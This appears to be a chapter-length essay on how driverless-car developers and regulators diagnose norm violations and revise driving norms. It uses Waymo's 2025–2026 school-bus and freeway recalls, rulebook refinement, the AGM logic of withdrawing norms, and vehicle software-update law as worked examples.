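The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In October, engineers studying a rise in such events traced the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The update reached the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which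 already had the new software. The company knew of no collisions and 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November.

### What happened after the fix

Austin's school district had counted more violations than that. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office on 24 November, cites a district letter listing 19. In one, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street. In a memo quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district complained that five violations had happened after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the hotfix because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Only the software version on each car could show whether the hotfix had failed.

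Later violations are harder to explain away. School Transportation News reported that Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. The district had recorded 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five more in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holiday. Violations seem to have become rarer without stopping, though the numbers are small.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus on 12 January, a clear morning. The car approached from the opposite direction on an undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant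 answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and one more followed the Waymo.

This violation came after the fix, but it doesn't show that the fix failed at its task. The car did not move until a person gave it wrong information. The car was also on the other side of the road, where it could hardly have obstructed the bus.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total is confidential and that Waymo says it has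 made "significant improvements" and has had no citations since March.

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The period after the fix was much longer than the roughly nine weeks between the wide rollout of the faulty release and the end of the repair. If 40 of 100 incidents fell in those nine weeks and 60 in 25 later school weeks, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 2.4. That would be an improvement, but the rate would still be unacceptable for a norm that protects children.

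Waymo's reply has a different weakness, because it counts only breaches that led to a citation. Suppose the cars have met 20,000 stopped school buses since March and one breach in three leads to a citation. By the 3/n rule, the true breach rate could be as high as 3 / (20,000 × ⅓), or about 1 in 2,200. Waymo could publish much better evidence, because it evidently counts its cars' encounters with school buses. Its chief safety officer said in January that the cars handle thousands of them a week (Education Week, 2026).

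### Telling the causes apart

A car that passes a stopped school bus may have failed to detect the signals, misjudged what the bus was about to do, ranked the wrong norm first, or followed bad advice from a person. Engineers can tell these causes apart by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same software in a simulator and correcting one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | Correction in the replay |
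|---|---|
| Wrong perception | Insert the true state of the lights and stop arm |
| Wrong prediction | Substitute the true intention of the bus, or the previous release's prediction |
| Wrong priority | Leave perception and prediction alone, and rank the bus signals first |
| Human error | Change the remote assistant's "No" to "Yes" |

If correcting an error keeps the car stopped, that error was necessary for the breach. More than one correction may work. For the autumn 2025 fault, correcting either the prediction or the priority should have been enough, so an engineer who stopped testing after one correction worked might have repaired only the prediction.

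Recorded road users cannot react to the car, but this hardly matters when the test is only whether a stationary car begins to move. A single end-to-end network is harder to test because it may have no separate prediction to replace. Engineers can still edit the stop arm out of the video and see whether the car's behaviour changes, but a wrong prediction and a wrong priority may produce the same behaviour.

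Waymo's account of the autumn fault is plausible because the behaviour appeared with the release that changed the predictions. But the filing contains no replay results, and the company had an interest in describing a fault it had already fixed. Running the new ranking on the old recordings would show how many of the early incidents disappear and how many need another explanation.

If the assistant had answered "Yes" in the January incident, the car would presumably have stayed stopped, which makes the assistant's answer a cause. Two questions remain open. The first is why the car needed to send a query about a bus with strobing lights and two extended arms in daylight. Its perception may have been uncertain, or Waymo may have required confirmation every time. The car's logged confidence in the signals before it sent the query would distinguish these explanations.

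It is also unclear why the assistant answered "No". Waymo could show the same images, with the same question and time limit, to 20 other assistants. If most of them also answered "No", the problem would be the images or the interface, and retraining one employee would help little. If nobody else did, an individual mistake would be more likely. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

A single assistant's "No" should not have been enough to release the car, because waiting unnecessarily delays the car by a minute or so, while driving on wrongly may kill a child. If assistants make this mistake once in 200 questions, requiring two of them to agree would reduce it to once in 40,000, but only if their errors are independent. Two people looking at the same poor image will often make the same mistake, so the car should also stay stopped whenever its own sensors detect an extended stop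 arm.

The public record does not show what caused the other incidents after the fix. The causes could be further wrong answers, missed signals, or failures of the new ranking. NHTSA had asked Waymo for most of the evidence needed to distinguish between these in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall filing. The request covers the role of remote assistance and, for each incident, the exact software version and a synchronised display of the video, the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

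### Closed lanes and police signals

In Waymo's freeway recalls, it is also hard to tell whether the cars failed to recognise a hazard or gave it the wrong priority. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

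Each car's log should show whether the software had marked the lane as closed. If it had and the car entered anyway, the software gave the closure the wrong priority. If it had not, perception failed first, and engineers would have to replay the drive with the closure inserted to find out whether the priority was wrong too. Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Fixing both problems at once is reasonable when workers are at risk, but if breaches return, engineers who never separated the causes have to start the diagnosis again.

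The breaches returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. The resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles.

| Recall | Stated cause | Limits on driving before a fix | State of the fix |
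|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | New predictions and a wrong priority | None in school-run hours, despite Austin's request | Finished in November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing it |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Wrong priority, failed recognition or both | Freeway driving restricted from 19 May | On all driverless vehicles by 29 June; similar breaches from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | "Unusual circumstances", not explained further | Freeway rides stopped | Not ready by the end of November |
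| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Car lost sight of the officer | None reported | Finished on 6 November, before the filing |

Running the June software on the October recordings would help to explain why the problem returned. If the June software also enters the closed lanes, the original repair was incomplete. If the June software stays out but the October software enters, a later release undid the repair, just as retraining undid repairs to the research planners that Li and colleagues tested. Public accounts of the November recall do not make clear which happened.

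The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software may have treated the hidden officer as one who had left. A driver who has been told to stop should stay stopped even if a truck passes in front of the officer. Testers can check whether the car does the same by hiding the officer for one, two and five seconds in otherwise identical scenes. If the officer had signaled the car to proceed, it should instead slow down and confirm that the way is clear, because the officer may have changed the signal while hidden.

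In both the school bus fault and this one, the cars began to obey but stopped obeying too soon. A test that ends once the car stops would not detect either fault. Tests of any duty to wait should therefore run until the duty ends and include distractions during the wait.

The day after the three incidents of 9 November, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes these rolling roadblocks, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, but stayed behind the police car anyway. The Waymo may have detected the police cars perfectly and predicted their movements well. If no rule or training example covered a weaving police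 car, the cause was a missing norm, which none of the four corrections in the replay table would reveal.

### A procedure for diagnosis

These cases suggest the following order of work.

1. Save the complete record before anyone deletes it. For violations without a crash, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after. The record should also include the software version, the predicted and planned paths, and everything the remote assistant saw and answered.
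2. Compare the record with a source outside the car, such as a bus camera, since the log may contain the error that caused the breach.
3. Limit where or when the cars drive if another breach could seriously hurt someone. This should not wait for the diagnosis.
4. Search the whole fleet's records for similar encounters, and count the lawful ones as well as the breaches. NHTSA asked how often each Waymo car had met a stopped school bus, because a number of breaches means little without the number of encounters.
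5. Replay the breaches, correcting one suspected cause at a time and continuing after the first correction that works.
6. Run earlier releases on the same recordings to find out when the behaviour began.
7. If everything worked as designed, look for a missing or badly written norm. Repairing that means changing the norm, which needs approval from whoever has authority over it.
8. Test the repair on encounters that the engineers did not use to develop it, and in scenes where the repaired norm conflicts with others. After Waymo's hotfix, for instance, someone should decide what a car does if it is waiting for a school bus and an ambulance comes up behind.
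9. After deployment, count breaches separately for each software version, so that cars still waiting for the update don't make the repair look worse than it is.

Waymo could also have taken the sixth step before the August release. Replaying recorded school bus stops with the old and new software would have revealed the cases where the car moved off only with the new software, even though the engineers had meant only to improve the predictions.

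### When to restrict driving

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. Waymo refused. When it announced the recall, it said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The company has been quicker to restrict driving in other cases. It limited freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area incidents. NHTSA noted that when the company's cars drove into standing water, it tightened the weather limits and updated its maps while still working on a software fix. One likely reason for the difference is cost. A robotaxi service can avoid freeways or heavy rain for a while, but the hours Austin listed include most weekday commuting.

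A better argument against Austin's demand is that the children might have been no safer if Waymo's passengers had travelled with human drivers instead. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, and five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January.

But Waymo had options besides stopping its cars for eight hours a day or carrying on as before. It could have gone back to the software from before 20 August, if that did not bring back a worse problem. It could have routed cars away from streets with bus stops at the times the district's buses use them. It could also have made the cars treat every stopped school bus as active until the bus drove off, and not let remote assistants overrule this. If the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, a tenth of them have their signals off, and waiting for each of those adds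 a minute, the whole fleet would lose a little over eight hours a week. That is about as long as Austin wanted each car to stop on a single school day.

The last option is a software change, which needs testing before it reaches the fleet. Limits on streets, hours or weather are cruder but can start the same day. A developer should therefore begin with one of these limits whenever a repeated or unexplained breach could kill or seriously injure someone, and replace it with a narrower one after testing.

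Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. A month later, cars drove between cones in another region. After the May events, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, nine days after it started to install the new software. Further breaches followed in the autumn. As far as the filings show, having a fix in place was enough to resume. A stricter condition would require evidence that the breach rate had fallen below a limit set in advance.

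Suppose the fleet met 5,000 closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November and entered 11 of them, a rate of 1 in 455. To show with 95% confidence that a new release has cut this rate to a tenth, the developer needs about 13,600 encounters without a breach. Collecting them at the same pace would take 109 days of freeway driving, and the restricted cars would not be collecting any. Test cars with human drivers can gather some by running the new software without letting it steer, while engineers record whether it would have entered the lane. Simulation can supply more, but its differences from real roads limit what it can show. The test encounters should include cones, ramp signs, unplanned closures and rolling roadblocks in several regions, because Waymo's later freeway breaches did not all resemble the earlier ones.

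The developer can then return its cars to freeways one region at a time, at first with trained drivers in them. Before the first car returns, the developer should write down the conditions for taking the cars off freeways again, so that nobody has to argue about whether a new breach is serious enough while the fleet is still driving.

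## Revising the norms over time

After a car breaches a norm, engineers can change the car, or someone with authority can change the norm. Waymo's school bus hotfix changed the car and left the duty to stay stopped as it was. If a state had instead allowed driverless cars to creep past stopped school buses, it would have changed the norm, and the same driving would have become lawful.

Checking the old behaviour against the old written norm shows whether an update is a repair or a change of norm. If the behaviour violated the norm, correcting the behaviour is a repair. This test works only if the norm is specific enough to determine whether a behaviour violates it. When Tesla announced the mitigation of "minor tailgating behaviors" without stating a following distance, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had restored a norm or adopted a new one.

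A company can also present a change to a norm as a repair. Suppose a monitor flags every pass that leaves a cyclist less than 1.5 metres, which is 8% of passes. Engineers lower the threshold to 1.3 metres and call this a recalibration. The breach rate falls to 1%, but the cars drive as before. Publishing the median gap alongside the breach rate would expose this.

### Reasons to change a norm

| Reason | Example | What to establish first |
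|---|---|---|
| New law | The Highway Code adopted the 1.5-metre figure for cyclists in January 2022 | When the rule takes effect, and which training data is older |
| New territory | A British fleet expands to Germany, where the figure is 2 metres outside built-up areas | Which norms differ in law and which only in custom |
| Unforeseen conflict | An ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus | That the norms really conflict and the car did not misread the scene |
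| Shift in moral opinion | People stop tolerating close passes | That the shift lasts and does not depend on how a survey words the question |
| Changed customs | Pedestrians step out more often because automated cars always stop | Whether the cars caused the change |

A new rule can make old recordings misleading. In 2019, the Highway Code gave British drivers no minimum distance for overtaking cyclists. A policy that imitates drivers recorded that year may therefore learn to pass too close by today's standards, even if those drivers drove well by the standards of the time.

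In a new territory, the developer has to separate the car's predictions about other drivers from the norms for its own driving. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", a Boston habit of turning left across oncoming traffic the moment the light turns green. A car new to Boston should expect other drivers to do this, but their habit doesn't justify the car doing it too.

### Learning from traffic that the cars have changed

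Automated cars learn from other road users, who in turn learn from the cars. Once the fleet is large, its recordings partly show its own influence on traffic. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, because a model's predictions change the outcomes being predicted.

Suppose human drivers leave cyclists 1.5 metres on average, and automated cars make 30% of all recorded passes. Each retraining copies the average gap in the recordings, but a reward for saving time takes off 5 centimetres. If the human drivers never change, the automated cars settle at a gap that falls short of the human one by

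shortfall = b / (1 − s)

where b is the 5 centimetres and s is the automated cars' share of the recordings. At 30% the shortfall is about 7 centimetres. At 80% it is 25, because the cars are then mostly copying themselves.

If human drivers also adjust to the traffic around them, the gap never stabilises. The average for all traffic falls by s × b, or 1.5 centimetres, with every release. After a year of monthly releases it is 18 centimetres lower, although nobody decided to give cyclists less room.

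A similar feedback loop can involve pedestrians. If the cars drive more assertively, people stay back from the kerb. The next recordings show pedestrians waiting, and the policy learns that it seldom has to stop for them. The log also contains fewer conflicts, which looks like an improvement. A developer who treats custom as a norm would then mistake the fleet's effect on pedestrians for public acceptance of how it drives.

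Some loops are beneficial, as when cars that keep to the speed limit slow the drivers behind them. Either way, the developer needs to know how much of a change in custom the fleet has caused. It can compare human drivers in two similar cities, only one of which has automated cars. If the median gap they leave when passing cyclists falls from 1.50 to 1.40 metres in the city with the fleet and from 1.50 to 1.47 metres in the other, the fleet may account for 7 of the 10 centimetres. This estimate assumes that the gap would have changed by the same amount in both cities without the fleet.

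The developer can weaken the feedback loop by labelling which recorded vehicles were automated, limiting automated vehicles' share of the training data, and keeping a set of recordings from before the fleet arrived. A written minimum clearance is the most reliable protection because its value does not depend on the recordings.

### Refining a rulebook

Adding to a rulebook may reverse some of the car's earlier preferences. Censi and colleagues identify three operations that never reverse a strict preference, in which the old rulebook ranked one outcome above another.

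Their example is a car with an obstacle ahead and four possible paths. A 1 means that the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third |
| Cross wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against blocked paths ranks highest and the length rule lowest. The lane-keeping and clearance rules are in between and are not ranked against each other. The rulebook therefore ranks every other path above stopping, and crossing above crossing wide. It does not rank squeezing against either way of crossing.

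The developer can refine this rulebook in three ways:

- **Add a priority.** If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is squeeze, cross, cross wide, stop. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is cross, cross wide, squeeze, stop. Both orders keep all the earlier preferences and settle the open one.
- **Combine rules of equal rank.** The developer can give lane keeping and clearance the same rank and replace them with a weighted sum. If clearance counts double, squeezing scores 2 and crossing scores 1, so crossing wins.
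- **Add a rule at the bottom.** A new comfort rule below all the others can only separate paths that used to tie.

The combined score has to rise whenever either of the original scores rises, as a sum with positive weights does. Taking the larger of the two scores can fail this requirement. If one path breaks only the clearance rule, and another breaks both rules, each as badly as the first path breaks that one, both paths get the same combined score and the preference for the first is lost. Xiao and colleagues compare trajectories by the maximum score within a class, so a developer who uses their method cannot rely on this guarantee.

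Adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom of the ranking is "potentially destructive", as Censi and colleagues put it. Suppose a new law forbids passing a stationary vehicle that has its hazard lights on, and the developer puts this rule at the top. Stopping, previously the worst of the four paths, becomes the best. This serves the law's purpose, but the rule would also leave the car stuck behind a delivery van whose driver has left the hazard lights on.

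The guarantee is therefore least useful for the rules with the highest moral stakes, since a new safety rule nearly always belongs near the top of the rulebook. It also does not cover removing a rule, swapping two rules or changing a number inside a rule. For all of these changes, the developer should run the old and new rulebooks on the same scenes, list every preference that reversed and show the list to whoever approves the norm.

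The safe operations work well for new territories. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook that developers adapt to each country by adding rules and priorities. Because refinement cannot undo a ranking, the base should contain only rankings that every territory shares.

### The logic of withdrawing a norm

Logicians have studied the same problem for whole legal codes. Around 1980, Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson analysed derogation, the withdrawal of a norm from a code. With Peter Gärdenfors, they developed this into a general theory of revising a set of statements, published in 1985 and known by their initials as AGM. It sets conditions that any withdrawal should meet, among them:

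- **Success:** the withdrawn norm no longer follows from the rest of the code.
- **Inclusion:** the withdrawal adds nothing new.
- **Vacuity:** if the norm did not follow from the code in the first place, nothing changes.
- **Recovery:** putting the norm back restores everything the withdrawal removed.

A new norm must become part of the code, and the code must stay consistent unless the new norm contradicts itself. This may require removing older norms.

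Removing a norm can take more than deleting a sentence, because the norm may follow from others. Suppose a code requires 1.5 metres of clearance and bans crossing a solid line. On a 3.5-metre lane, the two rules together forbid passing a cyclist, although the code does not state this ban. A legislature that wants to lift the ban can weaken either the clearance rule or the line rule. Either change would work, so logic alone cannot decide between them, and the legislature must judge which rule matters more. Britain weakened the line rule by adding an exception for slow cyclists.

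Recovery leads to a well-known puzzle. Suppose a code requires a gap of at least 2 metres, and therefore also of at least 1.5 metres. The legislature withdraws the 1.5-metre requirement, so the 2-metre requirement must be withdrawn too. A year later, the legislature reinstates only the 1.5-metre requirement. Under recovery, the 2-metre requirement returns too, although the legislature did not vote to reinstate it.

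This can happen only if the withdrawal left in place the norm "if the gap is at least 1.5 metres, it must be at least 2". Under that norm, a car could lawfully pass at 1.2 metres but not at 1.7. No legislature would want this, and many logicians have dropped the recovery condition for similar reasons.

The puzzle matters for software because rolling back a release should restore the earlier version exactly, while re-enacting a norm should add only what the authority has approved. The stricter rule should stay out unless it too is approved, even if an old configuration file has it next to the re-enacted norm.

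Repealing a norm normally ends it from a certain day, whereas annulling it means treating it as never having been valid. If a clearance rule changes in June, a monitor that checks a pass from March should normally apply the March rule. Each norm in the specification therefore needs a start date and an end date.

### What the law on software updates requires

The main international law on updates is *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing updates. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, says the assessment is an audit of that system. The system must also cover the years after production, according to *Software updates*, from the Dutch authority RDW.

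For each update, the maker has to consider whether

- entries in the vehicle's approval documents need to change;
- earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle;
- changes to the vehicle's functions affect its approval.

The maker must also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether approval was sought, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. Updates include changes to configuration parameters, according to Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156*. Changing 1.5 metres to 1.3 in a settings file is therefore an update, even if nobody retrains the network.

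If an update affects the approval, the maker applies for an extension or a new approval before sending the software to cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021) outlines this process in slides for the carmaker Stellantis.

Whether a change in driving behaviour needs fresh approval thus depends largely on what the approval documents contain. For driverless vehicles in the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires documents that cover the system's specifications in normal operation and its acceptance criteria. If these include a clearance of 1.5 metres, lowering it means changing the documents. If they refer only to "a safe distance", the maker could lower the clearance to 1.2 metres without changing a word. Asking about test results might still reveal the change, but only if someone had tested clearance. Approval authorities should therefore require the documents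 to state each important norm and its numerical value.

The UN's 2026 rules do not yet settle how the norms should be revised. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, when the period for objections ends. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the working group behind the rules listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for future work. The group has also asked for authority to draft amendments. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

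A Dutch proposal would rely on manufacturers' own change control instead of requiring a new approval for each model update. This makes sense for retraining that does not change the norms, but it is a poor way to handle changes to the norms themselves, because the manufacturer would be approving its own decision about other people's safety.

Two administrative problems affect accountability. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a case Germany reported in which one authority certified a maker's update system and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Germany wants the same authority to do both, but Britain has warned that this would have large consequences for makers that deal with several authorities. Another proposal would allow separate approvals for software on new cars and on cars already registered. That would help keep old cars up to date, but two cars of the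 same model might then follow different norms, and a cyclist could not tell which norms a given car followed.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for ensuring that its authorised vehicles remain able to drive themselves safely and legally. The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Regulations under the Act are to set the detailed requirements, so it is not yet clear which updates a company will have to report in advance. If traffic law changes, a car whose software has stayed the same may no longer be able to drive legally, so a company can also breach the conditions of its authorisation by not updating the software.

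### An update procedure

Suppose Parliament raises the minimum clearance for cyclists from 1.5 to 2 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. A developer could handle the change as follows.

1. **Proposal.** State the old norm, the new one, the reason for the change and who gains or loses by it. The cyclist gains half a metre. On a 3.5-metre lane, the car now has to extend 1.2 metres over the centre line instead of 0.7, which adds some risk for oncoming drivers.

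2. **Approval.** Parliament has settled the clearance itself, but the approval authority may still have to assess the new software. The regulator should also confirm any related number that the developer wants to change, such as the four-second margin to oncoming traffic.

3. **New specification.** Look for effects on other norms. In a 4.2-metre lane, the car used to leave this cyclist 1.5 metres without crossing the solid line. It now has to cross by half a metre, so crossing becomes "necessary" and the exception for slow cyclists starts to apply there. If the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, the exception does not apply, and the car has to wait where it could previously pass.

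4. **Retraining.** Sort the training data again. A recorded pass at 1.7 metres used to be a good example and is now a bad one. A runtime guard can enforce the new limit until the retrained policy is ready.

5. **Old tests.** Before running them, mark which verdicts should change. Of 10,000 stored tests, perhaps 300 involve a gap between 1.5 and 2 metres and need a new expected result. The other 9,700 should come out as before, and any that do not may reveal something that the policy forgot in retraining. For recorded drives, Xiao and colleagues offer a reproducible check, which fails a trajectory if it can find another that breaks the ranked rules less. The developer can run this check with the old and new rules on the same recordings.

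6. **Staged release.** Start with a small part of the fleet. If 150 cars each pass two cyclists a day, they make 3,000 passes in ten days. If none of these breaks the norm, the 3/n rule puts the breach rate below 1 in 1,000. Using all the cars in one town makes their behaviour more predictable for cyclists than scattering the new release across the fleet, though the developer then needs a similar town for comparison.

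7. **Rollback.** Decide in advance which results would stop the release and what would replace it. The previous release leaves only 1.5 metres, which is now illegal. The fallback should therefore be the previous release with overtaking of cyclists switched off, and the developer has to test that version as well. Cars still waiting for the update need the same restriction from the day the law takes effect.

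The last step is easy to get wrong because engineers usually think of the previous release as the safe one. After a norm changes, the company may no longer be allowed to use that release.

### Fixed and adaptable norms

Stable norms make the cars more predictable. A pedestrian who has learned how the cars behave at a crossing can rely on that behavior, and a court can establish which norm applied on the day of a crash. Developers also have time to collect enough encounters to show that the cars follow a norm, which may never happen if the norm changes every month.

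Frequent revision also weakens accountability. A company that can adjust its norms at any time can respond to each complaint by pointing out that the norms have since changed. Many small changes, each too minor for anyone to review, can add up to a large one.

On the other hand, fixed norms preserve mistakes. The German government expected that early driverless cars might need a person's approval to go round a stationary obstacle. That was a sensible precaution, but it would cause pointless delays once cars could judge the manoeuvre reliably. Mistakes also become harder to correct with time, because other people adapt to them. If pedestrians have spent five years learning that the cars stop for anyone near the kerb, switching to a better norm, under which cars stop only for people about to cross, could be dangerous at first.

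The sensible compromise is to fix the basic protections, such as the ban on ranking victims by age, and let numerical settings change within published limits. For example, a developer could set the margin to oncoming traffic anywhere between four and six seconds but would need approval for anything lower. The limits should apply to the total change since the last approval, so that the developer cannot avoid them by making a series of small changes.

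Developers should need approval to relax a norm, and also to make one stricter unless they can show that the change puts no group at more risk. Stricter protection for one person can increase the risk to another, as the wider pass does for oncoming drivers.

Review dates help prevent mistakes from becoming permanent. Permissions that favour the car, such as an exception to the solid-line rule, could expire unless someone renews them. Protections, such as clearance for cyclists, should come up for review on the same schedule but stay in force if the review is late, so that a missed committee meeting doesn't remove them.

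### Public deliberation and its costs

Experts often avoid the hardest choices. Awad and colleagues (2020) point out that Germany's ethics commission was clear on uncontroversial matters but inconclusive on contested ones, such as how to balance risk between passengers and pedestrians. They find this understandable, since taking a position would have required some members to defend an outcome they disagreed with. They argue that choosing between defensible sides of a trade-off is a heavy responsibility for a small group of experts.

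There is a good case for involving the public in revisions that move risk from one group to another, partly because people outside the industry may notice harms that vehicle logs miss. Governments usually consult the public only once they have a draft, when they have already chosen the options. Deliberation, in which a panel of citizens hears evidence and discusses it before deciding, can start earlier and, unlike a survey, allows people to change their minds.

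Awad and colleagues also warn that public opinion can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority. That last danger is a particular problem for cyclists. If 5% of adults cycle regularly, a random panel of 40 has two cyclists on average and a 13% chance of having none. Organisers can reserve places for cyclists, but the panel then no longer mirrors the population, so they should publish each group's votes separately.

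Deliberation also takes time. A panel might need six months to consider a question, during which a company with monthly releases would update its cars six times. Panels should therefore decide only on norms that affect how risk is shared, rather than on each release. Urgent repairs cannot wait for a panel, so a regulator may need to set a temporary norm, with an end date, until the panel reports.

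Whoever briefs the panel can influence the result. A close pass looks smooth in footage from inside the car but alarming from the cyclist's handlebars. For an important norm, a regulator could pay for two panels with separate organisers and briefings. If both reach the same conclusion, it probably does not depend on the briefing. If they disagree, the regulator should find out which evidence made the difference before changing the norm.
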